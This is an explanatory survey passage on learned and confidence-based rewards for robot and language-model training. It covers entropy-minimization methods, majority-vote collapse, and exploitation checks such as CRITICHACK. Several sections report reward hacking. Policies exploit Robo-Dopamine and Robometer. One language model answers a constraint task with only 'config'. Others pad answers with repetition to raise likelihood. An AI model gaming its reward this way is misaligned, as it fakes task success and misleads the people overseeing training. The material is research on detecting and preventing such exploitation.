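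Li and colleagues also standardize the reward by subtracting its mean on the training videos and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean adds the same constant to the reward at every step. This doesn't matter if all runs have the same length, but if a run ends at success, the constant can make finishing early more or less attractive. Waiting is slightly penalized if φ typically rises in the training videos, because the mean is then positive, and slightly rewarded if φ typically falls.

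To get the full guarantee, a designer could use γφ_t − φ_{t−1} and leave out the subtraction. The score depends on several recent frames, so those frames would have to count as part of the state. An agent might learn more slowly with the exact form, because changes over a single step are small relative to the noise in φ.

### DiTaR's own results

Agents with DiTaR succeeded more often and learned faster than agents with only the sparse task reward and RND. On MetaWorld, agents with DiTaR needed an average of 24% of their training budget to reach a success rate of 80%, compared with 68% for agents without a learned reward. These averages count a task as 100% if the agent never reached that success rate.

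Li and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter.

- **Change instead of level.** When they used φ itself as the reward, agents learned more slowly on several tasks, including pulling a coffee mug and opening a tap. On turning a dial, both versions did about equally well.
- **Separating relevant information.** With an ordinary encoder trained only to reconstruct video, MetaWorld success fell from 94.3% to 67.2%.
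- **History.** Without the preceding frames, agents learned more slowly on two tasks, did worse in the end on a third and made little progress on a fourth, pulling a handle.

The version with the ordinary encoder still did far better than Diffusion Reward in the same setup. Scoring change instead of confidence may explain part of that gap, but this version also had much more varied training videos and written instructions. A direct test would use the change in Diffusion Reward's entropy as the reward and keep everything else the same.

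DiTaR's reward also changed as intended when Li and colleagues repeated frames in expert videos. It fell by 21.1% on Bridge and 26.4% on videos of their own robot, whereas the rewards from VIPER and Diffusion Reward rose. Looping a segment lowered DiTaR's reward by only 3.5% and 1.0%. Shuffling neighbouring frames lowered it by 22.2% in MetaWorld but by only 3.2% on the real robot, where VIPER's reward fell by more. DiTaR is therefore not consistently better at detecting events in the wrong order.

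Shifting the camera changed its reward by 24.3% in MetaWorld and 4.2% on the real robot. Most of its training videos came from real robots, which may explain the difference. Training the encoders and the prediction network took about 240 GPU-hours, so a designer would probably want to reuse one trained model for many tasks.

DiTaR still relies on the sparse task reward, and Li and colleagues name this reliance as a limitation. Because of it, the experiments don't show what a policy would do with DiTaR's reward alone. The theory suggests the policy would have little to learn from, apart from the 4% that doesn't cancel.

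### Comparing a change with a successful one

A difference in scores shows that a situation has become more or less compatible with the task, but not whether the robot's last movement was right. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores the movement directly. Its model learns from successful demonstrations by people and robots, without examples of failure.

An encoder turns each camera frame into a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in a high-dimensional space. The model receives four frames and an instruction, and predicts the point that a successful execution would reach half a second later. The arrow from the starting point to the predicted one is the successful change, v. The arrow from the starting point to where the robot actually ends up is the real change, u. The reward compares the two arrows:

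r = cos(u, v) · m − 0.3 · (1 − m).

The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The size agreement m is the length of the shorter arrow divided by the length of the longer one.

| Actual change | Cosine | Size agreement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
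| Right direction, twice as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Perpendicular, right size | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Opposite direction, right size | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Standing still earns a reward of −0.3 per step when the model predicts a clear movement, and about 0 when it predicts almost none, as it might once the task is done. Neither reward is positive, though standardization later shifts all these values by a constant.

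Zhang and colleagues prove that small errors in the predicted arrow cause only small errors in the reward. If the correct and predicted arrows are both at least ℓ long and differ by ε, the reward changes by at most 3.3ε/ℓ. The bound doesn't limit how large ε can be in an unfamiliar state, where the prediction is still an extrapolation. It also becomes useless when the expected movement is very small.

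### Training on Dream2Reward alone

Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on two tasks from the LIBERO collection, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. They used the true success signal only for evaluation, not for training, which makes the test much harder for the learned reward than DiTaR's experiments. For comparison, they also trained policies on Robo-Dopamine, a model that estimates how far a task has progressed. Each result comes from five runs of 300,000 steps.

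The policies reached nearly full success on both tasks with Dream2Reward but solved neither with Robo-Dopamine. On the microwave task, Zhang and colleagues also measured exploitation directly by comparing the learned reward with true success at regular checkpoints.

| Measure | Dream2Reward | Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Average learned reward minus success rate, last quarter of training | 0.001 | 0.222 |
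| True success at the 20% of checkpoints with the highest learned reward | 1.00 | 0.005 |

The second measure is more informative, because the first depends on how one rescales the learned reward to run from 0 to 1. When Robo-Dopamine's reward was highest, the policy almost never closed the microwave. This is clear evidence that the policy exploited the reward, and the comparisons of Diffusion Reward lack evidence of this kind.

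The evidence for Dream2Reward is limited to two tasks in which the robot mainly has to push something shut, and to a comparison with one competing reward in the same setup. Zhang and colleagues didn't train policies on VIPER or Diffusion Reward.

Dream2Reward's rewards also don't cancel over a cycle the way differences of a potential do. Suppose an arm makes five correct movements, for a total reward of 5, then returns to the start in one movement five times as long. The return movement has a cosine of −1 and a size agreement of 0.2, so it subtracts only 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44. Ignoring the overlap between the half-second windows, the arm would gain 4.56 per cycle, while an arm that finished the task would soon stop receiving rewards. A real arm may be too slow for such a jump, and the policies in the experiments apparently didn't learn one, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

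### Tests on real robots

Zhang and colleagues also scored 400 recordings of a real robot (234 successes and 166 failures). The probability that a random success got a higher average reward than a random failure was 0.95 for Dream2Reward, 0.93 for a competing model called Robometer and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine. Using only the direction or only the size gave 0.92, and leaving out the instruction gave 0.80.

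The high figures call for some caution because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all the failures came from a robot policy. A score that perfectly separated human demonstrations from policy runs, but didn't distinguish the policy's successes from its failures, would also reach 0.93.

In a control experiment with the same trained network and recordings, Zhang and colleagues replaced the comparison of arrows with denoising energy, which measures how well the generative model explains the observed frame. This scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. The result is evidence against using a generative model's fit to the data directly as a reward. It doesn't test the entropy reward itself, because denoising energy is closer to a likelihood reward than to conditional entropy.

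In a final experiment, each reward model labelled a fixed set of recordings for four tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate. A learned estimate of future reward then guided the robot's policy. The policy succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 17% without guidance. Dream2Reward's gain over no guidance is too large to be chance. Its lead over Robometer could be chance (69 successes to 56), although it was ahead on all four tasks.

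## Entropy and confidence as rewards for language models

Confidence is easier to measure in text than in video. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before choosing each one. The entropy follows directly from these probabilities, without a diffusion model or imagined frames. In 2025, several teams used confidence as a reward to train language models on mathematics and programming questions without giving them the correct answers. A model earned reward when its predictions were concentrated on a few tokens, or when several of its answers to the same question agreed.

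The standard method instead has a program check each answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse task reward applied to text. It requires questions with known answers, which become scarce as models improve.

### Three rewards and a small example

Let p_t(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v at position t, T the number of tokens in the answer and V the size of the vocabulary. The token-entropy reward is the negative entropy, averaged over the answer:

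r = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) ln p_t(v).

Self-certainty measures how far the predictions are from a uniform distribution, which gives every token the probability 1/V:

r = (1/T) Σ_t KL(uniform ‖ p_t), where KL(uniform ‖ p_t) = −ln V − (1/V) Σ_v ln p_t(v).

With a majority-vote reward, the policy answers the same question N times. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if its final result is the most common of the N, and 0 otherwise.

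The table applies the first two formulas to a single position, with a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Predicted probabilities | Token-entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.71 | 2.42 |

The entropy reward is highest for the prediction that gives one token 97% probability, while self-certainty is highest for the prediction split between two tokens. Self-certainty weights every token's log-probability equally, so it depends heavily on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

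Suppose the model answers a mathematics question eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Under majority voting, each answer of 12 receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, even if 15 is correct. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* introduced EMPO, which instead groups answers by meaning and rewards each one with its group's share of the samples, here 0.625 for 12 and 0.25 for 15.

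### Measuring the policy instead of a separate model

Diffusion Reward's video model stays fixed, so the agent can raise the reward only by changing the frames the model receives. For language models, the reward usually measures the policy's own entropy. Suppose the policy splits its probability 60 to 40 between two ways of starting a solution, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. If training shifts the split to 97 to 3, the entropy drops to 0.13 nats and the reward rises, even though the question is the same and the policy hasn't reached a more familiar state.

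Low entropy in a language model's own answer indicates confidence, not familiarity, so rewarding it makes sense only if confident answers are more often correct. Even then, confident wrong answers get a high reward, and training can make a hesitant wrong answer confident.

A language model can also earn reward by producing predictable text, such as repetition, much as a robot arm can by standing still. Once a sentence has appeared three times, a fourth repetition is easy to predict.

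### Gains without correct answers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 35,000 mathematics questions and another on 25,000 programming questions. With negative entropy as the only reward, the models did about as well on most tests as models trained on checked answers, and better on LeetCode programming problems and two mathematics tests, AMC and Minerva. On LeetCode and Minerva, lowering the entropy directly by gradient descent, without reinforcement learning, also worked better than training on checked answers.

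Agarwal and colleagues also report limits. The gains in mathematics were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which may have been less capable at the task to begin with. Lowering entropy did not improve results on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality. They also used a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement-learning runs early. If they measured accuracy on that set, they still needed correct answers for it, and the results would not show any later decline.

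In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the token-entropy reward in a method called RENT. They also reran the competing methods TTRL, which uses majority voting, and Intuitor, which uses self-certainty. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, after training with each reward. GSM8K contains school mathematics; MATH500, AMC and AIME contain competition problems; and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

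| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.906 | 0.762 | 0.423 | 0.110 | 0.311 | 0.502 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 0.910 | 0.774 | 0.459 | 0.156 | 0.342 | 0.528 |
| Correct format only | 0.913 | 0.774 | 0.458 | 0.156 | 0.338 | 0.528 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 0.933 | 0.822 | 0.521 | 0.172 | 0.346 | 0.559 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 0.929 | 0.783 | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.337 | 0.555 |
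| Token entropy (RENT) | 0.911 | 0.823 | 0.518 | 0.270 | 0.365 | 0.577 |

All three confidence rewards beat a random reward on average, so confidence carries useful information. But the random reward produced about a third of RENT's average gain. RENT's clearest lead is on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the rise from 0.110 to 0.270 amounts to about five more problems solved per attempt.

Except on GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions, though without showing the model the answers. They cite GSM8K as evidence that the gains carry over to new questions. For this model, RENT raised the GSM8K score by only half a percentage point, slightly less than the format reward did. RENT beat the format reward on GSM8K for three of the six models they tested, and by a wide margin only for Mistral-7B, which rose from 0.381 to 0.492.

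Other results were larger or required less data. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics tests from 33.7% to 51.6%. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten gradient steps. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from one question without its answer, so it probably had most of the ability before this training.

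### Longer training and collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested how long such gains last in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (This is not the He and colleagues team that developed GARDO.) They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with a majority-vote reward and once with correct answers. At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the other on three competition tests. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Shafayat and colleagues had already studied reward hacking with majority voting in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

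He and colleagues then tuned five confidence rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly and didn't collapse within one pass. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average token entropy or high average log-probability led to repetition. For example, if an answer has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.059, which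 raises the reward. Agarwal and colleagues add up the entropies instead. The same repetition would then raise the total from 50 to 59 and lower the reward, which discourages padding but favours short answers.

According to He and colleagues, Zhang and others (2025) suggest that the rise and fall occurs because models first learn the expected answer format and later stop using the less predictable linking words that help them reason. Learning the format can't fully explain the pattern, since RENT beat the format reward on four of the five tests in the table. He and colleagues also found that untuned models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner, so high starting entropy doesn't protect a model from collapse.

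### Why confidence becomes a worse guide

He and colleagues' analysis of majority voting explains both why the reward helps and why it can do harm. Suppose the policy gives the majority answer with probability p, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training fully optimizes the reward before the next vote, the new probability is

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

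Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In the example with eight answers, if the policy's initial probabilities match the answers' shares and β is 1, three rounds raise the probability of answering 12 from 62.5% to 97% and lower that of answering 15 from 25% to 2%. This makes the model much more accurate if 12 is correct, but if 15 is correct, the model almost stops giving the right answer. Real training moves the probabilities in the same direction, but more slowly, because it takes only one step per vote.

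Once all eight answers to a question agree, they all get the same reward. GRPO, the algorithm used in many of these experiments, compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, so the model learns nothing more from the question, whether the answer is right or wrong.

He and his colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the top answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

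This process alone doesn't explain such a deep collapse. The proof by He et al. assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. If so, every question that started with a correct majority would keep it, and accuracy would level off. But in all seven models they compared under aggressive training settings, the majority-vote reward eventually matched the true reward less than 1% of the time, so the majorities must have changed. All the questions share one set of network weights, so the policy may have drifted towards a way of answering that produces agreement whatever the question.

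Confidence can become less informative even when training uses correct answers. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used correct answers to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Afterwards, both probabilities were higher, but the gap between them was smaller. Adding a term that pushed entropy down made the overconfidence worse, and terms that kept entropy up reduced it. Jin and colleagues call this a potential correlation, and the comparison covers only four settings of one model. But a confidence reward is designed to push entropy down, so it probably does at least as much damage.

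Jin and colleagues also found that accuracy can improve without a lasting drop in entropy. When they kept entropy near its original level, final accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher than when they let it fall. During training, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test, so a designer can't use falling entropy as a sign of progress.

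### Small datasets and suitable models

The collapse depends on the amount of training data. Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, He and colleagues' model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that with few problems, the model changes its answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour. In line with this, the model moved only about half as far from the original with 32 problems as with 512. This may also explain why Prabhudesai and colleagues saw steady gains on AIME and AMC, which have 30 and 83 problems.

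In a harsher test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers used as labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. As with the random reward in the RENT comparison, some of the gain apparently doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers. A higher test score is therefore weak evidence that the reward separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

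The starting model also affects how long the reward matches the true reward. With majority voting on the full dataset, the reward for Llama-3.1-8B had stopped matching the true reward by step 40, and the reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost stopped doing so by step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model trained further on worked solutions, the match stayed above 80% throughout.

He et al. propose using the time to collapse to choose a model for ordinary training with correct answers. Among seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from such training, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training did. He et al. define collapse as the point where the majority-vote reward matches the true reward less than 1% of the time. Checking this requires correct answers, although they say the test does not.

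Self-verification, in which a model checks its own solutions, may keep working for longer in training than a confidence reward. In experiments, He and colleagues tested it on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value. These puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but many other tasks have no comparably easy check. The policy seemed to exploit the checker around step 200, but the checker's accuracy then recovered, and the models solved more puzzles than models trained with an entropy reward.

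### Confidence alongside a true reward

Confidence can also supplement the true reward. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMPG, a method for language-model agents that shop on websites, search for information or do simulated household chores. EMPG gives the agent a bonus for an action if the agent's next step then has low entropy. This incentive is similar to the one in Diffusion Reward, except that the entropy is still the policy's own.

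The method also makes larger updates for confident steps, so it penalizes confident mistakes in failed runs more heavily. Wang and colleagues intend this to counter what they call "hallucinated confidence". The correction depends on knowing whether the run failed, and a confidence reward alone can't provide that information.

EMPG did considerably better than ordinary GRPO in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When Qi and colleagues reran it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the advantage was smaller. EMPG completed 73.7% of household tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, a difference well within the variation they report. It succeeded on 60.8% of shopping tasks, compared with 56.8% for GRPO.

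### Likelihood under a frozen model

If a separate, frozen model computes the reward, the policy can't raise it just by becoming more confident. But it can still learn to produce text that the frozen model scores too highly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, although its reward uses likelihood instead of entropy.

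Models were trained on requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as a limit on repeated words. The usual reward is the share of constraints the answer meets, so a model can score well while neglecting the request itself. After training, one model that was asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times answered only "config".

Yoon and colleagues tried to prevent this with a bonus for answers that fit the request. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the request but not the constraints. An answer that meets at least one constraint gets an extra

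0.1 · e^ℓ.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated quality from 1 to 10, and length is in tokens.

| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Mean log-likelihood | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| With likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

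The bonus raised log-likelihood well above that of the original model's answers, but quality dropped to 1.91. The constraint reward alone had already lowered quality to 2.16, so the bonus isn't responsible for the whole drop. The answers became long and repetitive only with the bonus, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

The policy exploited the bonus even though it was small. At the average log-likelihoods in the table, the bonus was about 0.02 for the original answers and 0.05 after training, while meeting every constraint earns 1. GRPO normally divides the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt by the standard deviation of those rewards, so if all the answers meet the same constraints, even a tiny bonus determines which ones training favours.

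The frozen model's scores accurately reflected how easy repeated text is to predict, but the most probable output was not a typical one. Freezing the scorer prevents the policy from changing the reward but doesn't make the reward measure quality. An entropy reward from a frozen language model would probably have the same weakness, because the model's next-token predictions also have low entropy on repetitive text.

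Yoon and colleagues' solution, CALIF, stops rewarding likelihood above a certain level. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The frozen model scores both answers given the request alone, and these scores normally serve as the lower and upper limits. An answer that scores between the limits gets a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the lower limit keeps only its constraint reward, and one above the upper limit gets nothing.

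Quality fell to 3.51 without the upper limit, as answers grew to 780 tokens, and to 2.16 without the lower limit, as they shrank to 106 tokens. The full method preserved quality but met far fewer constraints than the constraint reward alone. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model did worse. It restored quality to 3.98, but the share of constraints met was then 23%, barely above the 22.22% before training.

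As with the typicality test for images, a policy could in principle get around CALIF by mixing improbable passages with predictable ones. The experiment showed little sign of this. The share of distinct two-token sequences was 0.698, almost the same as before training.

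## Testing a learned reward for exploitation before and during training

Before training on a learned reward, a team usually checks whether it scores recordings of successful runs higher than recordings of failed ones. During training, the team watches the success rate. *CRITICHACK* (Luo et al.) found that a reward can pass both checks while the policy learns to act on the wrong object.

### A reward that passes both checks

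The main task was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A run succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The learned reward came from Robometer, one of the models that ranked real-robot recordings well in the Dream2Reward tests. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) adapted a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to score a robot from eight video frames and a written instruction. They trained it on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures. Some training examples paired a video with another task's instruction, and others played part of a video backwards to represent progress being undone. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's estimated probability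 of success at the last frame as the reward.

They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. On 512 runs of the initial policy, the AUROC was 0.850. For successes against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure hides this because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong object. Most of the other 352 made little progress, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914:

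(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, after 5,040 training episodes per run. The ground-truth reward is the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer opened.

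| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, any of these rewards would have seemed satisfactory. The published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer runs, 89% of wrong-object failures exceeded that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

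RoboReward-8B scores a whole run from 1 to 5. Its developers, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), report evidence in favour of accuracy tests in *RoboReward*. On three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of policies trained on it. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues compared versions of a model from different stages of its training, so accuracy varied widely, and they measured only success, which also rose in the drawer experiments. An accuracy test can therefore indicate how much a reward will help without showing which failures will grow along with success.

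These failures can occur in familiar states. The initial policy already produced them, and robot recordings often show an arm opening a drawer. Robometer's mistake is about which drawer the instruction means. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer, runs that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. Under the instruction "pick up the cup", both kinds of run scored below 0.02. A penalty for unfamiliar states would do little to prevent this mistake. An entropy reward might not help either, because a video model trained on drawers could make equally narrow predictions for both of them.

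### Which outcomes grow

If training fully optimizes the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, the new probability of each run is proportional to

initial probability × exp(reward/β).

Here β acts as a temperature, and a lower β means stronger optimization. Suppose successes score 0.60, wrong-object failures 0.55 and other failures 0.10, and β is 0.5. With the study's starting rates, the calculation is:

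| Outcome | Initial rate | exp(score/0.5) | Product | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 3.32 | 0.571 | 31% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 3.00 | 0.424 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 1.22 | 0.839 | 46% |

Wrong-object failures score lower than successes but still become more common, because both replace other failures that score even lower. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is higher than the mean of the runs it is compared with, which is 0.25 in this example. In the actual study, Robometer's mean scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs.

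Under stronger optimization, it matters more which outcome has the highest scores. The next table shows the effect of lowering β and of scoring wrong-object failures at 0.65 instead of 0.55.

| β | Success (wrong object scores 0.55) | Wrong object (0.55) | Success (wrong object scores 0.65) | Wrong object (0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 23% | 30% | 27% |
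| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

In the first case, wrong-object failures increase and then mostly disappear. In the second, success more than doubles before it collapses. The two cases look almost the same at β = 0.5, so a designer can't tell from early results which one to expect.

Real scores vary within each outcome, so strong optimization favours whichever outcome has the highest individual scores. On a second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 runs with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also observed a collapse in a simplified version of the drawer task, in which the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences that steer the robot's movements. In one such experiment, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

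The formula was fairly accurate for the main drawer task, although training there limited the size of each update instead of penalizing distance from the initial policy. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 initial runs until the mean reward rose as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2. An exact match is unlikely because training also creates new behaviour, which can't be reproduced by reweighting what the policy already does.

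### Predictions made before training

The policy determines which outcomes compete with each other. In another task, the robot had to stack the target, a bright red cube, on a wooden block while a decoy cube was nearby. The initial policy largely chose a cube by its position, so favouring one position meant stacking one cube more often and the other less often. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues therefore compared decoy stacks with target stacks instead of with all runs, and made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training.

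With a near-red decoy in the second position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55. As predicted, decoy stacks became more common, rising from 20% to 69% of runs. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and target stacks 0.73, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, also as predicted. Comparing the decoy stacks' score with the mean of all runs, 0.34, would have wrongly predicted an increase. In the third arrangement, the decoy was in the second position but was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer scored blue stacks so low that the first position was better on average, and decoy stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

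The rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it to training of the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. The check needs only 120 to 512 runs of the initial policy, whereas one training run takes 5,040 episodes. But someone has to label the outcomes and work out which ones compete, and the stacking results show that a mistake there can reverse the prediction.

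### A physical robot and a repair

Luo and colleagues also ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm without further training, using a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Training in simulation | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

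Training with Robometer led to 14.2 points more wrong-object failures than training with the ground-truth reward, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The interval is wide, so the size of the effect on hardware is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

The last row shows a fix that needs no labels and no change to Robometer. After each training run in simulation, the program restores the saved state for each of the eight frames, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show it closed, and the run no longer looks like progress. The mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27.

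Training on this reward raised success in the simulated drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames a second time without resetting any objects didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

Two simpler repairs failed. The first subtracted the score under an instruction naming the wrong drawer, but the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The second gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This rule would have denied reward to 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes because they moved another drawer that far, and training on it reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

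Re-rendering requires a simulator and a list of the objects that should stay still, so it can't correct a reward during training on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object. Lee and colleagues had already trained RoboReward-8B on successful videos paired with wrong and nearly correct instructions, but it still amplified the failure. Such examples may have to match the objects in the scene more closely.

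### Overoptimization curves

One sign of exploitation is that true performance rises and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed how to measure this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models.

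They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d).

Here a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly reward errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of d² = 6.25. This corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000.

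*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that a KL penalty worked like early stopping in its experiments. The penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy, though the paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-N did for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

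*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, and correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the decline in quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, and the policy has to choose an answer using M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Apart from constants and a factor for how many answers suit a given prompt, the largest possible gain is

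√min(K, ln M).

Once K exceeds roughly ln M, moving further from the initial policy can't increase the possible gain, because the comparisons contain too little information. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, which only doubles the useful KL budget and raises the possible gain by about 40%.

Their experiments covered this range of data and used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the gold reward. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and left policy training to future work.

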